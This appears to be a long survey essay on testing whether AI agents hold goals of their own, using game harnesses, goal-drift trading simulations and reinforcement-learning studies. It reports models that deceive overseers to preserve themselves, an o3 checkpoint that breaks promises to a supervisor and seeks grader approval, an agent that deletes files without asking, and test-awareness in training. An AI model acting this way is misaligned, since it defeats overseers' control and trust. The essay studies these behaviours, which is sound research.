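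The average score on those 20 games rose from 24.5 to 27.3. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the revisions may not have helped. On the five games the models had feedback about, the average rose by 8.4 points. The models, like human developers, apparently fitted their harnesses partly to the games they had seen.

The final harnesses ranged from almost useless to nearly perfect. GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6 and 97.6 in the harnesses it built for itself. At extra-high effort, Opus 5 averaged 40.0 in its own harnesses and scored 100 in Tycho on the same 20 games. Tycho's developers had used all 20 games to select its design, so the gap doesn't show how much better people are at building harnesses for unfamiliar games.

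Even with the same finished harness, model and games, the average score ranged from 43.4 to 55.4 across ten runs. If a perturbation lowered an agent's score by five points in a single run, its effect could not be distinguished from this variation.

### Showing the agent a move that failed

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested whether small models become more likely to repeat a failed move once the harness has recorded it, with an error message, in the transcript. The eight models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the games were Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban. For positions where a particular move fails, Gumaan calculated

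corrective gain = log P(failed move before the record) − log P(failed move after the record)

A helpful record would make the gain positive. The average gain was −1.38 per token of the move, which means the record made each token of the failed move about four times as probable on average. When the models always chose the most probable token, they produced the failed move in 12% of cases before the record and 23% after it. A neutral acknowledgement that the move was received had almost the same effect as the error message. The models apparently repeated the move because it appeared in the transcript, as in the copying that Kwon and colleagues found.

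The effect was clear for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost the game. Four models showed the effect clearly, while Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat the move.

The models were very unlikely to choose most of these failed moves anyway. When a model had given the move a probability above 30% beforehand, the record reduced repetition from 91% to 38%. In real play, an agent's mistakes are usually moves it gave a high probability, because it chose them itself. The record therefore tends to help there, though the agent still repeats many failed moves.

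Gumaan also had two of the models play whole games in harnesses that handled failures differently. With the ordinary record, 72% of failed moves exactly repeated an earlier failure. This rate barely changed when the harness told the models not to repeat failed moves (71%) or replaced the failed move with a description of what went wrong (75%). Deleting the failure and asking again raised the rate to 94%, because a model that always picks the most probable token tends to give the same answer to the same input. Banning the failed moves eliminated nearly all exact repeats, but the share of moves that were illegal only fell from 81% to 79%, because the models made other illegal moves instead.

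Larger models may not behave this way, but the choice of harness can bias a perturbation test for a model of any size. In the game with two boxes, an agent that opens the left box out of habit would fail on its first try after the coin moves. If the harness then banned "left", the agent would have to open the right box and would seem to have adapted. If the harness instead deleted the record of the failure, an agent that wanted the coin but had misread the screen might keep opening the left box indefinitely.

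### Does the goal belong to the model or to the whole system?

The argument for attributing a goal to the model is that its weights stay the same when developers replace the prompts, memory and tools around it. A search program can find a route to a coin or a cliff equally well, so it adds ability but no preference between them. If a model went for coins in many different harnesses, none of which mentioned coins, the best explanation would be that the model itself had a standing goal.

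The argument for treating the whole system as the agent is that the model can do very little alone. It returns text and stops, and it can't pursue anything for longer than one reply unless something carries information to the next request. Sometimes the surrounding code also makes most of the decisions. The final harnesses that Opus 5 built for itself called the model only about 14 to 18 times per game and relied mainly on code Opus 5 had written in advance. In EvoBelief, too, code outside the model did much of the adapting. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that would adapt if its actions had different consequences, so by their definition the agent in that experiment is the whole system.

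Lehmann and Vahdati attribute the capability they measure to the complete system. For tests in which Astra could write and run its own code, ARC Prize likewise credits the results to the model and its tools together.

To predict how a particular product will respond to a change, an experimenter should test it with its usual harness of prompts, memory and tools. A goal set by the prompt belongs to this combined system almost by definition, since the prompt is part of the harness. To predict what the model will do in a harness that nobody has built yet, the experimenter needs evidence that the behaviour persists across harnesses.

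### Crossing models with harnesses

An experimenter can separate the two contributions by running several models in each of several harnesses. The numbers below are invented. They show how often an agent heads for a coin's new position after the coin moves, in three possible outcomes of such an experiment:

| Outcome | Model A, harness 1 | Model A, harness 2 | Model B, harness 1 | Model B, harness 2 |
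|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model matters | 90% | 88% | 40% | 42% |
| The harness matters | 90% | 45% | 88% | 43% |
| The combination matters | 90% | 45% | 50% | 48% |

The *interaction* measures how much the effect of changing the harness depends on the model:

interaction = (A in harness 1 − A in harness 2) − (B in harness 1 − B in harness 2)

In the last row it is (90 − 45) − (50 − 48) = 43 percentage points. Only model A in harness 1 reliably follows the coin, perhaps because that harness preserves reasoning that model B doesn't use. Testing one model in two harnesses, or two models in one harness, would miss this.

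Experiments on ability give mixed results. Zeng and colleagues ran three models, one of them at two levels of effort, in ordinary coding harnesses and in Schema. Schema raised all four scores by similar amounts, between 34.4 and 40.7 points, so there was little sign that the gain depended on the model or level of effort. But several scores in Schema were close to the maximum, which could have hidden such a difference.

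Lehmann and Vahdati swapped some of the harnesses that their models had built. Sol averaged 28.6 in its own final harnesses but only about 2.4 in those built by Claude Sonnet 5, so the harness was limiting the score. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, averaged only about 2.2 in Sol's harnesses, barely more than in its own, so in that case the model was limiting the score. This suggests that a good harness helps only a model that can use it. Lehmann and Vahdati didn't test Sol in Luna's harnesses or Sonnet in Sol's, so the interaction between model and harness can't be calculated for either pair.

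These scores measure how well the systems play. To study goals, an experimenter would run the same perturbation in every combination. Each combination would need a capability control, because a model may be able to reach the coin in one harness but not in another. Replacing the model with a program that picks at random from the options the harness offers would also help. If that program reaches the moved coin nearly as often as the model, the harness explains most of the apparent persistence.

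## What does the agent pursue when its goal is unstated or the cues conflict?

When the prompt names the target, moving the target mostly tests whether the agent follows the prompt. An experimenter can get closer to the CoinRun test by leaving the goal out of the prompt, or by changing the task so that cues which normally favour the same action favour different ones.

### Four cues in one room

A text game offers at least four cues about what to do. The *instruction* is what the prompt asks for. The *score display* shows what earns points. *Genre convention* is what players of such games usually do, which a model learns from its training text. *Earlier behaviour* is the record of moves in the model's context.

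Suppose the agent enters a hall with an open gate, a mushroom, a golden key and a bell rope. According to the prompt, nothing is locked and the game ends after one more action.

| Cue | What the agent reads | Action it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Get to the garden", which lies beyond the gate | Go through the gate |
| Score display | "Score: 6. Each mushroom: +1" | Pick the mushroom |
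| Convention of the genre | A golden key lies on the table | Take the key |
| Earlier behaviour | The agent rang a bell in each of the last ten rooms | Ring the bell |

The agent must be limited to one action, because otherwise it could do all four. If it goes through the gate, it has followed the instruction, and the experimenter learns little about what it would otherwise pursue. The experimenter next deletes the instruction, then the score, then the record. An agent that picks the mushroom until the score disappears, and then takes the key, ranks points above convention. The experimenter should also vary the order of the objects and sometimes let keys or bells earn the points, in case the model favors mushrooms or picks whatever comes first. A useless key can attract a model even when the instruction is present, as Arghal and colleagues suspected in their grids.

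An agent may keep acting after its instruction is deleted. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, interrupted recorded runs of household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The model could still see the earlier moves, and the prompt allowed it to ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household tasks, 36.7% in the science tasks and 94.6% in the shopping tasks.

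In household situations with an obvious next step, such as standing at a shelf with a book in hand, the model acted 99.7% of the time. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted 28.9% of the time and otherwise mostly asked questions. The recorded moves came from an agent that had a task, so continuing them was a reasonable guess. The results are better evidence that earlier behaviour can serve as an instruction than that the model has a goal of its own.

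### A grid game with an unstated trade-off

An instruction can also be incomplete. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) prompted five models to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but didn't tell them how to weigh finishing against saving energy or avoiding penalties.

The agent sees a window of five by five squares, some of which are reported incorrectly. It can use energy to look further, reveal hidden squares or trigger "rule tiles". It has to discover how these tiles work. If the agent has plenty of energy, a rule tile turns into a key fragment half the time. If energy is low and a hazard is adjacent, the tile becomes another hazard. Conditions change every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent to a fixed square every 50 steps. After step 100, the agent's actions become less reliable or use more energy.

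Each model played 50 games on each size of grid. The table gives the share of games won, followed by the average score and number of steps in the games it won:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48%; 5.5; 35 | 40%; −4.4; 51 | 26%; −28.3; 85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34%; 6.4; 23 | 22%; −0.5; 32 | 30%; −2.2; 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50%; −0.2; 43 | 28%; 5.0; 37 | 38%; −22.3; 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48%; 3.7; 31 | 42%; −3.1; 55 | 32%; −8.8; 53 |

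The fifth model, Qwen3-235B, won one game out of 150. It spent most of its energy early on, triggering tiles.

GPT-5 mini won less often than the other three models on the smaller grids but always needed the fewest steps. It looked around more at the start and then moved efficiently. Gemini 3 Flash won more often than Gemini 3 Pro on the 8×8 grid but also received more penalties. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest, with appropriate caution, that some models partly inferred two unstated objectives, to take few steps and to score highly.

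For one thing, the steps and scores cover only the games that a model won, so a model that wins only easy games looks economical. That is less of a worry on the largest grid, where GPT-5 mini won 15 games and GPT-5.2 won 13, yet GPT-5 mini took half as many steps. But an agent that cares only about reaching the door will also take fewer steps if it explores well. Luck matters too. By default the map has only two fragments and two rule tiles, and a player who triggers both tiles with plenty of energy still gets no third fragment from them a quarter of the time. (Hidden squares sometimes supply one.)

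The prompt also mentioned the other objectives. It described the model's job as "NOT just to finish" and stated that actions have costs, and the display showed energy and score on every turn. The instruction and the score display could therefore explain the profiles without any preference in the weights. Hiding the score, or awarding a point for every extra step, would help test this. If GPT-5 mini still took the shortest route when extra steps raised its score, it wasn't trying to maximize the score.

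### Goal drift in a trading simulation

The best-known experiments on conflicting cues test whether an agent follows an instruction under pressure to abandon it. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini manage an investment fund. These models are now several generations old. The system prompt instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Faster-growing companies polluted more, so it couldn't do both. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, but none ordered it to switch.

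The team measured drift as the share of the budget that an agent put into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it put there with pressure. If an agent invested 80% correctly without the emails and 60% with them, its drift was 0.2.

After 30 simulated quarters, agents with a plain prompt had drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 from the profit goal, but by only 0.25 to 0.37 from the emissions goal. This could reflect a learned preference for low emissions, or the environmental emails may have been more persuasive. Arike and colleagues don't claim to know which. A later experiment with coding agents, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), also found more drift from one goal than the other, and identified the agent's learned values, pressure and accumulated context as factors. Swapping the two goals is a good test for a default preference only if the pressure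 is equally strong in both directions. In the trading simulation, telling the agent that the goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift substantially.

In another version, the agent had to maximise profit, notice by itself when the fund reached $5 billion, and then switch to minimising emissions. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and drifted more after a longer profit phase. They failed mainly by keeping polluting stocks they should have sold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs.

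At the end, the team asked each agent what goal it was generally following. Some described a hybrid goal that nobody had given them, such as GPT-4o mini's maximising returns while respecting sustainability. When emails added pressure, some agents named profit alone. The agents might have acquired these goals, or they might have reread their mixed purchases and summarised them.

Further experiments suggested that the drift came from the record of the agent's earlier behaviour in its context. Filling the context with one repeated token, to the same length as the profit phase, caused much less drift. Emptying the context while leaving the portfolio intact removed the tendency to drift more after a longer profit phase. When the team replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. But an agent that copies random strings can't buy anything, and the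 measure counts unspent money as drift, so this result is evidence of copying and not of a new goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models and a more explicit prompt. The newer models barely drifted in 30 quarters of pressure, unlike GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison. In a further test, GPT-4o mini played for 30 quarters and drifted, and then a newer model took over for ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal. When the inherited record included a long period of pursuing a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

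The result depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and messages from administrators gave them reasons to treat the sickest first. Most models followed the instruction, and most returned to it even after inheriting a record of decisions that had drifted from it. If they had a standing goal of helping the sickest, the instruction usually overrode it.

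Menon and colleagues also tested conflicting cues more directly. In one test, a model played for profit for 15 quarters before they edited its system prompt to ask for low emissions. In another, the system prompt asked for profit and a user message immediately asked for low emissions.

| Model | New system prompt or earlier behaviour? | System prompt or user's message? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | New system prompt | System prompt |
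| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New system prompt | User's message |
| Qwen3-235B | Earlier behaviour | System prompt, less consistently |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning | Earlier behaviour | Mostly user's message |

All four patterns occur, so how these models rank on a single test of "goal stability" would depend on which cues the test used. As of early 2026, pressure alone rarely affected the newer models in this simulation, but a misleading record still affected several of them.

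### How training chooses between cues

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, repeatedly trained small maze agents to see what makes them prefer one cue to another. Nobody outside the companies that develop leading language models can retrain one a hundred times to do the same. Each maze agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. In that training, the colour red and the cross shape predict reward equally well. A maze with a red diamond and a blue cross separates the two cues, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

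Brown and Young tested 298 agents, some trained on one object and others on one object and then a second. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

One influence was salience. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on red crosses mainly sought crosses, but one trained on red diamonds mainly sought red things. The other influence was the order of training. Features rewarded in the first stage stayed attractive after the second, and a feature that already had value stopped new ones from gaining much value.

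Brown and Young capture this with a simple model. The vector φ lists an object's features, w represents what the agent has learned so far, and the matrix S describes how easily each feature gains value and how learning about one affects the others. The object's value is φ · Sw. Training on it raises this value to a target, 1 ÷ τ:

w<sub>new</sub> = w + [(1 ÷ τ − φ · Sw) ÷ ‖S<sup>T</sup>φ‖²] S<sup>T</sup>φ

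In other words, training makes up the difference between the object's current value and the target, and more salient features get more of the increase. Putting the paper's fitted S into this equation, and starting from zero for simplicity, gives these values as percentages of the target:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33 | 67 | −4 |
| Red diamond | 56 | −14 | 44 |
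| Red diamond, then red cross | 75 | 25 | 42 |

In the last row, diamonds keep nearly all their value even though the second stage never rewards them. Crosses end up with 25 instead of 67, because red already accounts for much of the target. An experimenter who knew only about the second stage would expect this agent to seek crosses. The full model also predicted the real agents' choices better than a version that ignored the first stage. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

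These agents were image networks with 4.8 million parameters, and each came from a single training run. The preference for shape probably reflects that type of network. The study didn't test whether pretraining acts as the first stage for a language model, with genre conventions learned then surviving all later training.

Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about language models. They trained seven models to imitate recorded runs in which both the task description and the surrounding context predicted the next move. They then swapped in a different task for which the recorded move was wrong. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded move more often the longer they had been trained. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put a phone in the drawer. Adding a penalty that kept predictions sensitive to the task raised Qwen3-8B's average success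 in unfamiliar settings from 42.5% to 47.6%. The penalty serves a similar purpose to placing the CoinRun coin at random in a few training levels.

### From a consistent default to a standing goal

If a model collects coins in 90 of 100 fresh conversations in which nobody mentions a goal, collecting coins is evidently its default behavior, but a standing goal is only one possible explanation.

When its goal is unstated or the cues conflict, an agent may follow the most common convention in its training text. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs in which agents had memory and time but no task. The agents' activities differed systematically between models, and the paper attributes these activities to training on human writing. Following a convention can produce behavior as consistent as pursuing a goal, so more runs of the same prompt wouldn't distinguish the two.

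The model may also be guessing what the user wants. In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a personal agent deliberately vague requests, such as deleting "the large files that are causing lag" from a folder that might also contain important backups. In every vague case, the agent filled in the details itself instead of asking. The audit had only 34 cases across six categories, all with one underlying model. An assistant that treats "here is a game" as a vague request will naturally try to play well. Guessing that it should play well would also help a model in ARC-AGI-3, whose games don't state their objectives. Reinforcement learning may strengthen this tendency to guess by rewarding responses that meet the grader's criteria.

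Finally, the model may do little because it's unsure what to do. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed agents among public-service records with open-ended prompts. The agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced something or chose a task in only 18.7%. In about a third of runs, their reasoning mentioned needing an instruction. They said they wanted to leave the records alone in only 0.8%, though an observer might infer this from their inactivity. When given an explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs.

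Each of these explanations makes a different prediction when the experimenter changes the wording, persona or genre:

| Variation, with no goal stated | Agent with a standing goal of collecting coins | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The same map is a dungeon, a museum or a crime scene | Takes the coins in all three | Convention: takes them only in the dungeon |
| The user mentions that collecting coins is dull to watch | Still takes them | Guess at the user's wishes: leaves them |
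| Waiting collects the coins in one version and forfeits them in the other | Waits only in the first | Inaction: waits in both |
| The agent plays a merchant, a hermit or nobody in particular | Takes the coins each time | Convention: the hermit leaves them |

Changing the genre can also change what the user seems to want. For example, a user who presents a crime scene probably wants the evidence left in place. The experimenter should therefore also tell the agent, in every genre, that all moves are equally useful to the user.

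Personas need particular care. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 interactive scenarios in which an AI character's survival or assigned task conflicts with human interests. In the text-only version, a judge model classified GPT-5 as putting people first in 84% of scenarios where saving them meant sacrificing itself, but in only 52% where it could preserve itself by deceiving its overseers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 80% and 10%.

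This result may reflect a default of self-preservation, but the model may also be following a familiar plot from fiction about AI, because the scenarios name the character, threaten to replace it and offer concealment as a way out. An experimenter could rewrite them with a human accountant who faces dismissal after an ethics review. If the model had the accountant conceal just as much, the original result would be weak evidence that the model pursues its own preservation.

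A model that leaves the coins when it plays a hermit may still have a standing goal of collecting them but set it aside for the role, so one failed variation doesn't rule the goal out. Collecting the coins in every variation would be much stronger evidence of the goal, especially if the agent gave up points or took long detours to get them. Even then, the model might be following a convention, since its weights store conventions as well as goals. If the convention held in every genre and persona, and the model found new ways to follow it whenever the old ones stopped working, no change of wording would distinguish it from a standing goal.

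## Do reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning respond differently?

The evidence on reasoning models so far is mixed. More reasoning helped GPT-5 avoid illegal moves on chess boards with scattered pieces, but it led another model to treat a puzzle about infertile rabbits as the familiar version. Neither result shows what reinforcement learning contributed. Either the training or the written reasoning could affect what a reasoning model does when a key stops working.

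### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing two commercial models such as GPT-4o and o3 can't separate these effects. The models may also differ in size, pretraining text and every later stage of training, and OpenAI publishes few details about these differences. If o3 performs better after a rule change, the reason may be that its pretraining text included more about games.

A better experiment runs the same perturbations on two *checkpoints* of one model (saved copies of its weights), one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. The comparison also needs a control that learned to write out reasoning without any reward. Developers can produce one by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Every version should have the same token limit for each move.

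In an invented example, the old key stops working without notice, and the experimenter counts how often the agent switches to the new one in time. Both kinds of training start from the same checkpoint:

| Version of the model | 200 tokens per move | 4,000 tokens per move |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 40% | 50% |
| After imitating written reasoning | 45% | 72% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48% | 78% |

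With 4,000 tokens each, reinforcement learning beats imitation by only six percentage points. If the experimenter ran the starting checkpoint with 200 tokens and the final model with 4,000, reinforcement learning would seem to add 38 points. Testing several token budgets is safer than testing one, because a tight limit can cut a reasoning model off before it answers.

Comparing only a model's first and last checkpoints can miss changes that happen during training. Olmo 3 is a family of open models with published checkpoints from every stage of training. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measures how often the models mention that someone may be testing them. They almost never did so during pretraining. The rate rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply when the models trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning.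 It also roughly doubled between two 32-billion-parameter models that differ only by about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning.

### A key that may have jammed

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) wrote all the pretraining data themselves so that they would know what it contained. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In each game, obstacles block the way out of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. For example, a locked chest might come with a key and a hammer.

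Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. If the lock has changed, the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so when the key fails, the player can't tell whether it jammed or the lock has changed.

Let ν be the probability that a lock has changed. After the key has failed k times, the probability becomes

π(k) = ν ÷ (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2<sup>k</sup>)

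because a changed lock always defeats the key, while a normal lock does so with probability 0.2 each time. With ν = 0.05, one failure raises the probability from 5% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.19), or 21%. A second failure raises it to 57% and a third to 87%.

If the player has one attempt left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better when π exceeds about 0.44. If the lock changes 5% of the time, the best policy is to try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

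The scripted player that produced the training games was less decisive because it calculated the right probability but switched tools with that probability. It picked up the hammer 21% of the time after one failure and 57% after two. The models learned to imitate it almost exactly.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave the models outcome-reward training, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a short step limit. They used GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model attempts the same problem several times, and attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. The table shows the probability of choosing the hammer over the key:

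| Chance that the lock changes | Failures so far | Correct belief | Before training | After training | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Training moved each probability towards the better choice, although the key earned most of the rewards and this might have made the models more likely to persist with it. With one attempt left after two failures, a model that picks the hammer 56% of the time gets past the lock about 47% of the time. Picking it 77% of the time raises this to about 52%, and always picking it would give 57%. On new problems, the training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

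With locks that change 5% of the time, an experimenter who tested these models only after one failure would conclude that reinforcement learning had made them stick rigidly to the key, whereas testing only after two failures would suggest that it had made them flexible. The same training produced both changes, and it rewarded the same thing throughout.

### When the right move is rare

The models could learn to switch at the right time because their training games included examples of it. To see what would happen with fewer such examples, the team mixed in games by a second player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to be useful. The more games this player contributed, the smaller the share of training games in which someone picked up the hammer after two failures.

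Nine out of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch when the hammer appeared in one of 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in one of 232 or less often. Training even cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. The algorithm can reward only the moves a model makes, and these models hardly ever tried the hammer, while the key kept earning rewards.

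In 191 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for either none of the nine tested obstacles (138 runs) or all nine (53 runs). In the other 19, it learned to switch for some of them. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule of trying the other tool after a failure.

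Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict a run's chances before it began. If every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from the group. What counts is the number of groups in which at least one attempt switches in time and wins. Let q be the chance that a single attempt at a problem does this, N the number of attempts in a group, and r the number of times the problem appears. The expected number of successful groups is

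D = Σ r × (1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>)

where the sum is over the different problems. A run had about a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch when D was 10, an even chance when it was 35, and a nine-in-ten chance when it was 80.

This explains why large groups did badly. A run of 102,400 attempts can cover 25,600 problems in groups of four, or 400 problems in groups of 256. If 5% of locks have changed, the hammer works in only about 20 of the 400 problems, so the model can learn to use it from at most about 20 groups. With groups of 256, the model learned to switch in one out of ten runs, compared with nine out of ten with groups of four. When it saw the same 400 problems eight times each, it learned in all ten runs. More training also helped with the hammer that had appeared in one of 232 decisions. With four or eight times as much training, the model learned to use that hammer in 15 out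 of 20 runs.

The same algorithm and reward can therefore produce an agent that switches tools after two failures or one that keeps turning the key. In a perturbation test, the first would appear to pursue the exit and the second to repeat a habit. The difference may come from luck, the training budget, or how often the pretraining text showed the right switch. *Select and Improve* (2026) also emphasises the variety of the pretraining data, because it found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from that data on different problems.

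If a trained model fails a perturbation test, it would help to sample an earlier checkpoint many times in the altered game. If that checkpoint never makes the move the change requires, later training had little chance to reward that move, and the failure is weak evidence about the model's goal.

The models in this study had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens. The number of successful groups remained the best predictor across twelve variations in learning rate, model size and other settings, although how many were needed changed. The models didn't write out reasoning, so the experiment isolates the effect of reinforcement learning but can't show how reasoning models use their extra tokens.

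### Chess and games with hidden rules

Comparisons of larger models are less controlled. In *LLM CHESS*, 15 reasoning models and 29 others played against an opponent that moved at random. The reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%.

Some of the other models played legally but couldn't win. Qwen2.5-Max followed the instructions in all 30 of its games and drew 29. It probably couldn't work out how to force checkmate, although the results alone could suggest that it was playing for a draw. Individual models also differed widely from the averages. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 60% of its games by failing to follow instructions, while GPT-4o lost none that way.

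Two further experiments suggest that training doesn't explain the whole gap. Setting the same model to reason for longer raised its score by up to 20 points, on a scale where a win counts as 100 and a draw as 50. When the harness supplied the board and the legal moves instead of making the model request them, o4-mini's score at low reasoning effort rose from 73.3 to 96.7.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with a different task in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed eight models short records of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack, and asked them to infer the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as a chess piece that moved any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one of the invented chess rules, models without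 extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The other games showed similar gaps.

Jin and colleagues explain this with a model of how errors build up. At each step of reasoning, the model poses a smaller question and adjusts its answer. If e is the current error, the next error is

(1 − γα) × e − γε

where γ is the size of the adjustment, α measures how well the question is aimed, from −1 to 1, and ε is random noise. Suppose the error is 10 and γ is 0.5. A well-aimed question with α = 0.8 reduces the error to 6, ignoring noise, while a misleading one with α = −0.4 increases it to 12. The next step then starts from the worse answer. A long chain of reasoning can therefore do harm if it begins with the wrong idea of what a piece is doing.

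This is a plausible account of how reasoning could make an agent worse at discovering an unannounced rule. But the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because the models weren't matched. The one listed as DeepSeek-R1 has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the original R1. It is probably a model that learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, which would make it closer to the control than to a model trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, one of the models being compared, also judged whether each answer was correct.

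The two studies also measure different abilities. The chess-playing models already knew the rules and needed to look ahead, whereas Jin and colleagues' models had to guess unfamiliar rules from a few examples and never played a move. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so either gap may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

### The same weights with and without reasoning

Some models can answer either directly or after reasoning, so an experimenter can compare the two modes without changing the weights. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, using Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants of the game. They sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game, then measured how often the moves were optimal and how much they varied.

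They measure variety by entropy, which is zero if a model makes the same move all eight times and log 2, or about 0.69, if it makes each of two moves four times.

The original model used the same weights in both modes, but the team also fine-tuned two pairs of models, training one model in each pair to answer directly and the other to reason first. They compared the modes in the original model and in each pair, on positions from the fine-tuning data and on new ones, making 24 comparisons across the four games. Reasoning reduced the variety of moves in 21 of them, and in the other three both modes already produced nearly the same move every time. The reduction was largest in the original model. Reasoning substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe, while in the variants it made little difference or made play worse. Sha and colleagues suggest that a model starts with a slight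 preference for one move and strengthens that preference as it reasons.

Some perturbation tests sample an agent's first move many times after a change. If a reasoning model heads for the same square in 19 out of 20 samples, it may look more committed to a goal than a model that divides its moves between two squares. But if both squares are equally good, the consistency is not evidence about its goal. The experimenter should count how often the agent chooses any of the best moves, rather than how often it repeats the same move.

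The fine-tuned versions also show why a comparison needs a control trained without rewards. Sha and colleagues trained one version on written reasoning that assessed every legal move and ended with a single optimal one. It played accurately in the positions it had trained on but with almost no variety. Supervised fine-tuning had narrowed its play without any reinforcement learning. Another version, trained on all the optimal moves in each position, was similarly accurate and kept much more variety.

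### One training run at successive stages

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a large model's goals. It studies checkpoints from a single o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Its question resembles the one about the coin in CoinRun. During training, an automated grader scores the model's answers, usually in line with what the model's developers want. When the grader and the developers agree, a model that does what the developers want behaves exactly like one that seeks the grader's approval.

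To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code while users prefer the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = share using the style when the grader prefers it − share using the style when users prefer it

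The documents had to describe both the grader's and the users' preferences, because a model that aimed to please users might otherwise have assumed that they liked the same style as the grader. The researchers could not just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models can be suspicious of such statements. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), includes a case in which GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader and the users as a test and sided with the users. The same problem could affect a game in which the model is told in the prompt that coins no longer earn points.

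Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training. Preferences among the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law) changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

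| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. If the experimenters had tested the late checkpoint only when it believed that honesty earned rewards, they would have found it more honest than the early one.

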